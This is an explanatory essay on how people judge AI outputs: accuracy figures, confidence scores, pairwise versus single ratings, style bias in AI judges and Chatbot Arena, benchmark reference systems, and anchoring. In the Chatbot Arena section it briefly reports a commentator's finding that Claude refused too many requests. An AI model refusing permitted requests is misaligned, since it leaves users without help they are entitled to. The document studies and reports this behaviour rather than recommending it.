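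People can know that a system makes mistakes without knowing what a particular error rate implies. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) had people try to detect deception with the help of a machine that was 87% accurate. They told some groups that its accuracy was lower, in one case only 50%, which is no better than a coin toss when there are two possible answers. People who were told 50% still trusted the machine more than people who were given no figure, and only slightly less than people who were told 87%.

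People may take any figure as a sign that somebody has tested the machine. They may also read 50% as a middling mark, as in many exams, without asking what guessing would score. When Lai and Tan explained the 50% as a frequency, participants interpreted it more sensibly, and their trust was no longer significantly higher than with no figure. The explanation also lowered participants' own accuracy by about 7%, presumably because the figure was false and the machine was much better than it implied.

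### Accuracy shown with confidence

A stated accuracy is an average, but many systems can also give a confidence score for each prediction. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) gave 1,224 MTurk workers both kinds of information in the speed-dating task. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the observed accuracy on the first 20 dates was 55% or 95%. The model's confidence scores were either all between 0.5 and 0.8 or all between 0.8 and 1. After each date, participants estimated how likely the model's prediction was to be right.

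Before people had seen the model's record, high confidence scores raised their estimates of its accuracy by about 7 points among those whose model was getting 55% right. But the scores had no reliable effect on how often people followed the model. In the same groups, a stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised the estimates by only 2.7 points, yet people switched to the model's answer 5.5 points more often.

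The next table shows the effects, in standard deviations, after people had seen the record. Each row compares the higher level of one kind of information with the lower level.

| Information | Belief that the prediction is right | Agreement with the model | Switching to the model's answer | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
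| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

People rated confident predictions as more likely to be right but did not follow them more often. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may switch to a model's prediction only when their belief in it passes some threshold. For example, if someone's estimate of the chance that the model is right rises from 60% to 67%, their choice between two options shouldn't change, because following the model is the better choice in both cases. Participants may also have based their estimates on the confidence scores because both were numbers between 0 and 1.

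Ignoring the confidence scores was probably less of a mistake than it seems. For three of the four models, the scores had only a weak and statistically insignificant relation to whether a prediction was right. Each participant also saw scores from a single band, so they had little chance to compare low-confidence predictions with high-confidence ones. The experiment therefore shows that higher confidence scores across the board don't make people follow a system more. It provides much less evidence about scores that separate good answers from bad ones. Rechkemmer and Yin note that in earlier studies, where confidence was the only information about performance, it did affect people's trust.

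In the second half of the experiment, every model got 16 of the 20 dates right, whatever its earlier record. People who expected the earlier accuracy to continue were therefore too pessimistic if they had seen 55% (11 of 20) and too optimistic if they had seen 95% (19 of 20). But they had no way of knowing this, and equally good models would rarely differ that much by chance.

### Accuracy explained by analogy

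People might also make poor use of an accuracy figure because they don't fully understand it. A study by He and colleagues tested this with 281 people who decided whether to approve ten loan applications. Participants saw details such as the applicant's income and credit history, made a decision, and then decided again after seeing an AI system's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read the figure and was told that the system was about as reliable as the five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains or AstraZeneca's covid vaccine.

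Neither the figure nor the comparisons significantly changed how often people followed the system. Their final decisions were right 54% of the time with no figure, 55% with the figure and 48% with a comparison. The system was right on seven of the ten applications, so anyone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 70% of the time.

The drop to 48% was statistically significant but hard to explain, because the measures of reliance hardly changed. He and colleagues suggest that the comparisons reminded people that the system could fail, which made it seem riskier than their own judgment. But participants made their first decisions before they saw any of this information, so the group shown comparisons may just have been worse at judging loans.

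People who knew the subject of the comparison well felt that they understood the system better, but they didn't rely on it more appropriately. The study by He and colleagues did not test whether their understanding really was better. Of the 57 participants who disliked the comparisons, 14 thought the percentage was clear enough by itself, and another 14 didn't know the subject well enough to use the comparison. One participant, who usually finds weather forecasts wrong, thought the same of the system. People's opinions of what the system is compared to can affect how they judge the system, and their opinions of how reliable forecasts or trains are may differ considerably from official statistics.

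In a follow-up, 248 people worked with all three comparisons. Their average familiarity was 1.7 out of 6 for French trains and 5.1 for weather forecasts, yet they relied on the system about equally with each comparison.

The results of Gaole He and colleagues fit those of Yin and colleagues better than they first appear to, since a stated accuracy of 60% or 70% hardly affected people in Yin's speed-dating task either. Gaole He's team avoided figures of 90% or 95% because, at those levels, people would almost certainly have won by following the system. An analogy might have more effect with a figure that people respond to even without one.

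### Knowing one's own accuracy

He and colleagues think their participants probably overestimated their own skill, which is plausible, though they didn't measure it. In a pilot, 20 people who judged the ten applications without help were right 43% of the time, worse than a coin toss. The researchers had deliberately included hard cases, and nobody told participants how badly people usually did on them. He and colleagues also cite an experiment by Green and colleagues, in which people who assessed risks for loans and pretrial release couldn't judge their own accuracy.

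An overseer needs to know her own accuracy to make use of the system's. On a question with two possible answers, if she and the system disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that it is the system is

system's accuracy × (1 − own accuracy) / [system's accuracy × (1 − own accuracy) + (1 − system's accuracy) × own accuracy]

The table applies this to two overseers, one who is right 60% of the time and one who is right 80% of the time.

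| System's accuracy | System right in a disagreement, overseer at 60% | System right in a disagreement, overseer at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 27% |
| 70% | 61% | 37% |
| 80% | 73% | 50% |
| 90% | 86% | 69% |
| 95% | 93% | 83% |

When a system and its overseer disagree, the system has a better than 50% chance of being right if it is the more accurate of the two. This holds even if they tend to make the same mistakes, although the exact percentages would change. If the overseers know nothing else about a question, the weaker overseer should always defer to a system that is right 70% of the time, and the stronger one never should.

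By this rule, nearly all participants in Yin and colleagues' first experiment followed the model too little. Only 68 of the 1,994 matched or beat the model's 80% accuracy on the first 20 dates. The rest would have done better, on average, by accepting all its predictions.

Yin and colleagues also split each of the five groups by whether participants could earn a bonus, and all ten resulting groups agreed with the model more after seeing their own score and the model's. This included people who had been told the model was 90% or 95% accurate, even though it scored only 80%, so they were apparently not comparing its score with the figure they had been given. Participants who scored above the 60% or 70% they had been told but below the model's actual 80% also followed it more, which suggests that people compared their own score with the model's observed accuracy. Among 75 such participants in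 one of the groups told 60%, the share of disagreements in which they switched to the model's answer rose by 15 percentage points.

This analysis was exploratory, and everyone saw both scores, so part of the increase may have come from getting used to the model. But in the second experiment, people who were told the model was 90% accurate and then saw it score 55% did not clearly follow it more, even if they had scored below 55% themselves. The large gap between the stated and observed accuracy may have discouraged them from following it. Still, Yin and colleagues sensibly suggest letting people try a task by themselves first so that they can see how good they are at it. A score over a series of decisions may be more useful than feedback on each one, which had little effect in the experiment by Green and colleagues.

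Exaggerating an AI's confidence can improve people's decisions when they underuse its good advice. Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* describes an experiment in which people answered two-option questions and stated their confidence. They then saw an AI's advice, also given as a confidence level, and could revise their answers. People got more answers right when the researchers exaggerated the AI's confidence. The AI was better at these tasks than the participants, who had relied too little on its advice when its confidence wasn't exaggerated.

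This is the reverse of the result with random expressions of doubt, which improved people's answers because the search engine was right only half the time. Both help when they push people towards the better source and do harm otherwise. An exaggerated figure also makes the system less credible once users notice the exaggeration.

### Recruiters with an 85% system and a 75% system

Accurate systems may also make people careless. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua reports an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters, some with help from AI, assessed 44 job applications. Recruiters with a system that was about 85% accurate spent less time on each application and judged the applications less accurately than those with a system that was about 75% accurate. Dell'Acqua concludes that a better system gives people less reason to make an effort.

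Jason Collins, who writes about behavioural economics, objects that the accuracy figures may have had no effect. Each recruiter worked with only one system and may have had little idea whether its accuracy was good or bad for software that assesses job applications. A reader, by contrast, sees both figures and can easily imagine recruiters relaxing with the 85% system and staying alert with the 75% one.

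The speed-dating results make this objection reasonable but don't settle it. With few exceptions, people who were told 60% behaved much like people who were told 70%, and people who were told 90% behaved much like people who were told 95%. Differences of five or ten points therefore often have little effect. But Yin and colleagues didn't test any figures between 70% and 90%, such as 75% and 85%, and people might well start to see a figure as high somewhere in that range.

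Carelessness also can't fully explain why the better system led to worse decisions. If the accuracy figures held for the applications in the experiment, a recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the better system would have been right about 85% of the time. To do better, a recruiter with the weaker system would have had to catch more than 40% of its errors without rejecting any good advice. If recruiters with the better system scored below 85%, they must have rejected some of its correct recommendations. An experiment could separate the effect of the stated accuracy from that of the advice by giving recruiters identical recommendations with different stated accuracies, as Yin and colleagues did with the dates.

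### When poor systems are common

Overseers sometimes have to choose a system before they can judge its answers. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau et al., 2026) simulated a market in which some AI systems were lemons (economists' term for products with hidden defects). Participants worked on three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten systems.

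Each system had an accuracy score and a data quality score, which represented how well its performance would carry over to new cases. The researchers varied how many systems were lemons and whether participants saw no scores or only the accuracy score. Another group saw both scores in the market with the most lemons.

Participants who saw no scores used AI too little when low-quality systems ("lemons") were rare and too much when lemons were common. They responded to the number of lemons but learned only a little over the rounds. Participants who saw the accuracy score did not delegate more often, but they chose better systems when they delegated. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons.

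The accuracy score helped less when lemons (low-quality systems) were most common. This is partly because a high score is weaker evidence that a system is good when most systems are lemons. Suppose, for illustration, that every good system and half of the lemons have high scores. In a pool of eight good systems and two lemons, nine systems have high scores, and eight of those (89%) are good. In a pool of two good systems and eight lemons, six have high scores, and only two of those (33%) are good. Erlei and colleagues also found that participants became worse at interpreting the score as lemons became more common.

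Participants who saw both scores avoided the lemons but still delegated too little. They handed over only about 58% of their predictions, although the systems they chose had a 90% chance of being right. They lost about 20% on average compared with delegating everything. On average, they did no better than people who saw only the accuracy score in a market with few lemons. Erlei and colleagues think risk aversion may be one reason. The overconfidence that He and colleagues suspect would have much the same effect.

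In this simulated market, buyers learn how good a system was after using it. People who oversee credence qualities, which can't be checked even after use, don't get this feedback, so they should find it harder to learn from experience. They also can't assume that published scores are representative, since providers have an incentive to reveal favourable results and hide unfavourable ones.

### Carrying a record over to new tasks

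In the speed-dating experiments, the researchers calculated the observed accuracy and showed it to participants. Most users have to form their own impression of accuracy, and they don't simply count right and wrong answers. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), people saw 30 predictions from a system that sorted sentences into categories. It made eight mistakes, so its accuracy was 73%. People put its accuracy at 66% when the mistakes were on easy sentences, and at 78% when they were on sentences that were impossible to classify.

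Both impressions were wrong about what had happened, but they may be more reasonable as forecasts, because a person who fails an easy question will probably fail harder ones too. AI systems often don't follow that pattern. A system may solve a difficult equation and then miscount the letters in a word, so an overseer who judges it by human standards of difficulty can be too confident or too doubtful about its next answer.

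In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan showed people a question that a person or a language model had answered correctly or incorrectly, and asked whether the same person or model would get another question right. They collected almost 19,000 such judgments across 79 tasks. People predicted other people's answers fairly well but were much worse at predicting those of language models.

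The researchers then used these judgments to estimate which questions people would give to a model. When mistakes were costly, larger models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose for them. A more capable model can do well enough on one task that people trust it with another they consider similar, where it then fails. Newer models make different mistakes, so the ranking is out of date, but the argument applies to any model, however capable, whose strengths and weaknesses go together in ways that people don't expect.

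This matters most for answers that nobody can check, because an overseer has to judge them by the system's record on other questions. If she has seen a chatbot correctly answer twenty factual questions about a disease, she may expect it to be equally good at choosing a treatment for a particular patient. But its record supports that expectation only if systems that answer such questions well also tend to choose good treatments, and she can't learn that from the twenty answers.

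### When a figure is useful

An accuracy figure is useful if it helps an overseer decide when to follow the system. Suppose an insurer tests a claims handler and an AI system on 400 old claims whose correct outcomes are known. The claims are like those the handler will see at work, and 100 of them concern water damage.

| Claims | Handler right | System right |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ordinary claims | 74% | 86% |
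| 100 water-damage claims | 80% | 60% |
| All 400 | 75.5% | 79.5% |

If the handler knew only the system's overall accuracy, she couldn't tell whether to follow it. If she also knew her own overall accuracy, she would follow the system on every claim and be right 79.5% of the time. If she knew both accuracies for each type of claim, she would follow the system on ordinary claims and trust herself on water damage, and be right 84.5% of the time ((258 + 80) / 400).

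The figures help her because she can recognise a water-damage claim. They would be much less useful if the system did badly on a kind of claim that she couldn't identify in advance. Each figure also needs to be based on enough cases, as with the categories of a benchmark.

The insurer would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the system. It would also need to show her the results in a form she can act on, such as a note on each water-damage claim to remind her that her own record is better than the system's. An overall percentage on every screen, like the one in the loan experiment, would probably change very little.

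Nobody has a set of old cases with known outcomes for an unrefereed proof or a novel treatment plan. The overseer can still learn how accurate the system is on the most similar questions that someone has checked, but she has to judge for herself how similar they are.

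## Judging answers side by side and choosing what to compare them with

An overseer who can't check an answer can ask for another and compare the two. AI developers collect many human judgments this way, by showing a labeller two answers to the same request and asking which is better. In other cases they show one answer and ask for a score. In Hsee's terms, choosing between two answers is joint evaluation and scoring one answer is separate evaluation. Each format loses information that the other keeps.

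### What a choice and a score leave out

Suppose a chatbot gives two answers about the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. One states twice the safe limit and the other three times. A pharmacist who has to choose will pick the lower figure, and that answer will be recorded as a win, just as a correct one would be. An "equal" button doesn't solve this, because it can be used for two answers that are equally good or equally dangerous.

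Rankings built from such choices have the same gap. Many use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength and predicts

chance that A beats B = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. Adding 10 to every strength leaves all the predictions unchanged. The model can therefore show which system is stronger and by how much, but no point on its scale marks an acceptable answer.

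A score can show whether an answer is acceptable if the scale's numbers have defined meanings. But some labellers are more generous than others, and a coarse scale hides small differences. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people judge answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, by scoring them and by comparing them in pairs. About 80% of the answers scored above 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the scores tied in 41% of pairs. When people compared the answers directly, they called only 31% of pairs equal.

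The paper's main finding is that the two formats disagreed on about 60% of pairs, but most of these disagreements involved a tie. Of the 500 pairs that people judged, 45% had a winner in one format and a tie in the other, and only 14% had opposite winners. People also disagree within one format. A fourth person's choice matched the majority of three others only about 63% of the time, even with half credit when just one side said "equal". Still, when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in about a third of cases (14.2 / 41.5 ≈ 0.34). Bansal and colleagues don't explain this convincingly. They write in their abstract that people gave dense answers higher scores but favoured accuracy when choosing, yet in their worked example people chose the dense answer and gave it a low score.

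Whether people choose between answers or score them can affect which system seems better. The researchers built two systems that pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers, one from GPT-3.5's choices and one from its scores. When people chose between these systems' answers and those of an older OpenAI model, the choice-based system improved on plain Alpaca by 11.2 percentage points and the score-based one by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the choice-based system improved by about 4 points and the score-based one by about 5.

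### When comparison works well

Some of the best evidence for comparing answers side by side comes from lawyers. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write legal work at three levels of quality for 30 realistic tasks, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief. They set the levels through their prompts, so they knew which version was meant to be better. Practising lawyers then either chose between two versions or scored one version against criteria that legal experts had written for the task.

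Choices recovered the intended order far better than scores did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, the average rank correlation was 0.91 for choices and 0.15 for scores, and choices took less than half the time. The high correlation came from combining many choices, because lawyers picked the better version in only 67% of individual choices (54% for scores). They made 1,530 choices, or 17 for each pair of levels on each task if the researchers spread them evenly. If each of 17 lawyers independently has a 67% chance of picking the better version, a majority will pick it about 93% of the time, while an overseer who makes one comparison alone still has only a 67% chance.

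The experiment also changed two things at once. Lawyers who chose saw two versions and judged each as a whole, while lawyers who scored saw one and worked through a checklist. The checklists may partly explain why scoring did poorly. But comparison has done better in other studies too. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged image captions faster and more consistently when comparing them than when rating them directly. In both studies the judges could check much of what they were judging, because the lawyers had the expertise and the caption raters had the picture.

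Comparison helps partly because it cancels a rater's leniency. A simple model of how an answer strikes someone is

impression = visible quality + weight × style + leniency + chance error

When the same person compares two answers, her leniency affects both impressions equally and drops out:

difference in impressions = difference in visible quality + weight × difference in style + chance error

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that when AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers, scored single answers, their scores shifted with the language, but they remained about equally good at picking the better of two answers. One judge picked correctly in 98% of English chat pairs and 97% of Russian ones. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) estimates that an AI judge's scores were about 4.5 times as noisy as its comparisons, but the judge still picked the better answer only 55% of the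 time when the difference in quality was smallest.

### Does comparison give style more weight?

Comparing two answers side by side does not remove the influence of style. If the answers differ in correctness but the overseer can't see the difference, her choice depends only on style and chance. This is a sound objection to comparison, but it applies to single scores too. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers who judged one answer at a time missed most of the errors in assertive answers. Comparison is worse than single scoring only if it gives style more weight.

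Hsee's theory gives a reason to expect length to matter more when people compare answers side by side. Someone who reads one answer may not know whether 300 words is thorough, much as students didn't know whether 10,000 entries was a lot for a music dictionary. Next to a 120-word answer, it looks thorough. People can judge tone without a comparison, as they could the dictionary's torn cover, so the theory predicts a smaller change for tone. Comparison can also expose real faults. If only one answer warns against taking a drug with alcohol, the reader has a reason to ask whether the other left out something important.

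Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested both side-by-side comparison and separate scoring in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using four open language models as judges rather than people. They recorded which of two answers to an open-ended question each judge preferred. Then they had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, with instructions not to change the facts. The rewrite reversed the judges' preference about 35% of the time when they chose between two answers, and about 9% of the time when they scored each answer alone.

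The three styles affected choices almost equally (35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%), so there is no evidence that side-by-side comparison made these judges favor length more than tone. Some rewrites may also have been real improvements, since the questions had no fixed answers.

Another of their tests avoids that problem by using formatting rules that a computer can check, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs. When both answers followed all the rules, the judges gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time if they scored each answer separately, but called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time if they chose between the two directly. The researchers then paired an answer that followed the rules with one that broke some of them. With either method, the judges usually favoured the right answer until the researchers made the other one more assertive. Their direct choices then became much less accurate,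 especially when the assertive answer broke only one or two rules, while their separate scores hardly changed.

The judges could have found the broken rules in the text. The original argument therefore overstates the value of comparison for AI judges, which can favor style even when the difference in quality is visible. *Style Outweighs Substance* likewise reports that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

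### Style in people's votes

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, is a public website that ranks chatbots by people's votes between pairs of answers. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry model behind the ranking. They measured length by

length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

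Lengths are in tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens get a length difference of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens get 0.33. The researchers also counted headings, bold text and lists. The statistical model then estimates each chatbot's strength together with the effect of each style feature, so a chatbot gets less credit for votes that its style would predict.

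Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first on hard prompts. These models are now old, but their changes in rank show how much a ranking can depend on style. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emojis and emotional tone to the features.

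The correction may also take away credit that a chatbot deserves. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a step-by-step explanation, for example, may make an answer both longer and better. Style also doesn't account for every surprising result. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a commentator's reading of the votes, notes that GPT-4o-mini often uses lists, but also finds that Claude refused too many requests. Voters can see a needless refusal and have good reason to mark it down.

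Arena's rankings can't show whether comparison increases the effect of length, because there are no matching scores for single answers. Bansal and colleagues found no clear difference in length between the answers people chose and those they rejected, but they capped answers at 128 tokens, which left little room for length to matter. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and AI judges compare deliberately flawed answers, and they report a worrying bias in how the judges treated factual errors. There is good reason to think that style influences people's choices between answers, but the evidence that it affects choices more than it affects scores for single answers is so far much better for AI judges than for people.

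### When a third answer changes the choice

In consumer research, a decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of two rivals but not clearly worse than the other. Adding it can draw buyers towards the rival that is clearly better than the decoy. The same could happen when labellers rank several AI answers. Suppose one answer is short and correct, and another is long and lists ten sources. A third answer that is just as long but lists only five sources may make the ten look impressive, although it provides no evidence about which of the first two is correct.

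Tripathi and colleagues tested two Llama 3 models for a broader kind of context effect. Each model ranked answers A, B and C, and then A, B and D. Replacing C with D reversed the preference between A and B in 10.5% of cases for the smaller model and 7.1% for the larger. When the replaced answer came first in the list, the figures rose to 17.0% and 13.5%.

Some of these reversals may have happened only because the models react to any change in a prompt, and the researchers did not design the third answers as decoys. The result is a reason to be cautious about AI judges that rank several answers at once, but it can't show that human labellers would do the same.

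### A useful rival for ranking

Comparing every system with every other soon becomes expensive, since 22 systems already make 231 pairs. Some benchmarks therefore compare every system with a single fixed one, called an anchor. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested 22 systems as anchors, using AI judges and 750 requests. The strongest and weakest systems made the worst anchors.

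OpenAI's o3, the strongest system in the set, beat every other system on about 500 of the requests. Those results did not help rank the others, because they had all lost. The ranking that used o3 as the comparator correlated at 0.82 with the ranking based on all pairs, compared with 0.96 when the comparator was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model.

A benchmark with a poor comparator also needs more requests. If one system beats another on 55% of the requests that separate them, reliably detecting the difference takes about 617 such requests. With o3 as the comparator, only about 45% of requests separated an average pair of systems, so the benchmark would need about 1,370 requests in total (617 / 0.45). Even with o3 Mini, the most informative comparator, it would need about 1,010.

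Middling systems are good to compare against when ranking others because they beat some systems and lose to others. But a system that usually beats a middling one may still not be good enough for the work.

### A safety grade that depends on a reference system

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops tests for AI. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe version 1.0, which sends chatbots prompts designed to elicit dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers. The prompts cover 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy. An automatic evaluator labels each answer safe or unsafe, and the grade depends mainly on

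relative rate = system's share of unsafe answers / reference system's share of unsafe answers

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of answers unsafe |
| Very Good | Relative rate of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Relative rate above 0.5 and below 1.5 |
| Fair | Relative rate from 1.5 to just below 3 |
| Poor | Relative rate of 3 or more |

MLCommons takes its reference score from the two safest systems that have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and relatively open weights. It uses the worse of the two scores, which guarantees both systems a rating of at least Good.

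Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 1.2% of the prompts. Its grade could be almost anything, depending on the reference:

| Reference system's unsafe answers | Relative rate | Chatbot's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 0.4 | Very Good |
| 1.0% | 1.2 | Good |
| 0.6% | 2.0 | Fair |
| 0.3% | 4.0 | Poor |

The chatbot gives 12 unsafe answers per 1,000 prompts in every row. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, so a chatbot that stays the same may get a worse grade later. The limit for Very Good is half the reference's rate of unsafe answers. Once that rate falls to 0.2%, the limit is 0.1%, the same as for Excellent, so any system that qualifies for Very Good also qualifies for Excellent.

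Dividing by a reference helps with some measurement errors. The evaluator tends to label safe answers unsafe, and Ghosh and colleagues argue that this matters less because the reference system suffers from the same bias. This is true if the bias multiplies both rates by the same amount, but not if it adds a similar amount to each. Suppose the true rates of unsafe answers are 0.5% for a chatbot and 1% for the reference, and the evaluator labels 1% of safe answers unsafe. The measured rates are then about 1.5% and 2%, so the relative rate rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the chatbot's grade falls from Very Good to Good. A dangerous chatbot with a true rate of 4% would benefit, because its relative rate would fall from 4 to about 2.5 and its grade would rise from Poor to Fair.

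MLCommons intends the overall grade for people without technical training who have to decide whether to buy or release a system. A grade of Good means that the system is about as safe as the reference, but they still have to decide whether that is safe enough for their purpose, such as a homework service for teenagers. The 1.2% figure doesn't measure the share of everyday answers that are unsafe, because the prompts are deliberately provocative. An expert attacker could probably get unsafe answers much more often.

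### Paid human work as the standard

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares AI systems with professionals on 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video production and game development. Most of the projects come from freelancers' past work. Each includes a written brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

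Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and imagine how a reasonable client would react. They give a 1 if the client would reject the AI's work, a 2 if it meets the brief as well as the professional's and the client would accept it, and a 3 if it is also better overall. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3.

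The evaluators also compared AI systems with each other. These comparisons were used to calculate Elo scores, on a scale where the professionals' work is set at 1,000 and a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being preferred. In October 2025 the best system, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5% and an Elo score of 509. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an automation rate of 0.8% and an Elo score of 411.

The comparison between the two systems shows that Manus should win about 64% of the time, but not that it failed 39 of every 40 projects. The automation rates show that both systems were far from replacing a freelancer. It is hard to tell from those rates which system was better, because they correspond to about six successful projects for one and two for the other, a difference that could easily be luck.

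The evaluators agreed on 94.4% of the accept-or-reject judgments, which is less impressive than it sounds because two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.951). Mazeika and colleagues also audited every AI project that evaluators had marked as a success. This is a better safeguard because it should reduce the false-positive rate, though it can't catch good work that evaluators wrongly rejected.

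Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists first but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. The lawyers' poor results with checklists suggest a similar problem. Comparing the whole piece with accepted work has a different problem, because the accepted work may not be typical. The freelancers averaged 89 earlier jobs on the platform and supplied the samples themselves, so they probably chose work they were proud of. Another competent professional might not match it every time, so 100% is a demanding target.

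### Which person should be the baseline?

The Remote Labor Index compares AI with specialists in each field, whereas Mazeika and colleagues note that earlier work by Hendrycks and colleagues compared it with well-educated individuals. Either standard could be called "human level", so a claim that AI has reached it means little unless it specifies which humans.

Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of questions about tenancy law correctly. On the same questions, the average adult gets 45% right, a housing lawyer gets 95%, and a tenant who spends an hour searching the web gets 60%. A company could truthfully advertise that its chatbot beats the average person, and a bar association could truthfully warn that it is much worse than a lawyer.

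For a tenant deciding whether to use the chatbot, the best baseline is whatever she would otherwise do. If that is an hour of searching, the chatbot looks useful. If a free legal clinic would see her tomorrow, she should compare the chatbot with the clinic's lawyer. A law firm that wants to replace its lawyers' advice with the chatbot's should also use the lawyers' 95% as the baseline, however badly the average adult does. Comparison with the average adult is more relevant to how broadly capable AI has become than to whose advice to take.

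The person who would otherwise do the work is also the hardest baseline to measure, since that person differs from user to user. A fair test has to compare people who have the AI with people who don't, because users may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. In the experiment with medical questions, people who saw AI replies that expressed no doubt did worse than people who had only a web search. Comparing the AI's answers with people's unaided guesses would not have shown this harm.

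Beating the alternative may not be enough either. A patient who would otherwise guess might do better with a chatbot that is right 60% of the time, but if the wrong answers are dangerous, she may be better off doing nothing until she can see a doctor.

### Fixed and relative standards

A fixed standard is most useful when someone has to decide whether an output is good enough to use. A limit of 1 unsafe answer per 1,000 will mean the same thing next year, and a system can't meet it just because its competitors are worse. A ranking always puts some system first, even when every system would fail a fixed standard.

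But somebody has to choose the limit, and how strict it is depends on the test. If MLCommons replaced its prompts with harder ones, the same 0.1% would be a stricter requirement. A limit can also be too far from current performance to separate the systems people can choose from. When Ghosh and colleagues wrote, no system had reached the 0.1% required for an Excellent, which they had set to encourage progress.

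A relative standard adjusts for the difficulty of the test, since harder prompts will usually raise the reference system's rate too. It also suits a buyer who has already decided to use some chatbot and wants the safest one. But the grade can change when the reference does, and a reader who sees only the grade can't tell why.

AILuminate uses a fixed limit for its top grade and relative limits for the rest. A report could remove most of the remaining ambiguity by printing the numbers behind the grade, for example "Fair: 1.2% of answers unsafe, compared with 0.6% for the reference system". A buyer could then compare the chatbot with its rivals and check it against her own limit.

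## How a first answer or number pulls later judgments

People's estimates can move towards a number even when it has nothing to do with the question. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), called this anchoring. They proposed that people often estimate a quantity by adjusting an initial value, the anchor, and usually adjust it too little.

In their best-known experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. According to Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, the researchers had rigged the wheel to stop at either 10 or 65. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. The 55-point difference on the wheel therefore moved the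 median estimate by 20 points, or 0.36 for each point, although a number from a wheel should not have moved it at all. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

People can also produce their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little from that result.

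Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler offered a different explanation of anchoring in 1997, based on selective recall. In an example from Collins, people who are first asked whether Elvis was older or younger than 75 when he died tend to guess a higher age than people who are first asked about 45. On Strack and Mussweiler's account, considering whether he might have been 75 brings to mind whatever people know that fits an old man.

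The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people adjust too little, more time and effort should help. But if the anchor affects what they remember, more thought may only turn up more evidence in its favour, and they would do better to look for reasons it might be wrong.

### Measuring how far people move

An overseer's anchor might be a colleague's grade or the AI's own answer, and unlike a random number, these usually contain some information. Psychologists study how people use such information with the judge-advisor design. A participant, the judge, makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The usual measure is

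weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose an overseer thinks a repair to some AI-written code will take 40 hours, the AI estimates 60, and she settles on 55. The weight she gave the AI's advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75, because she moved three quarters of the way from her estimate to the AI's. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her own estimate and 1 if she had adopted the AI's.

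Whether 0.75 is too much depends on how good the adviser is. If the two make independent errors and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that gives the smallest average squared error is

best weight = own error² / (own error² + adviser's error²)

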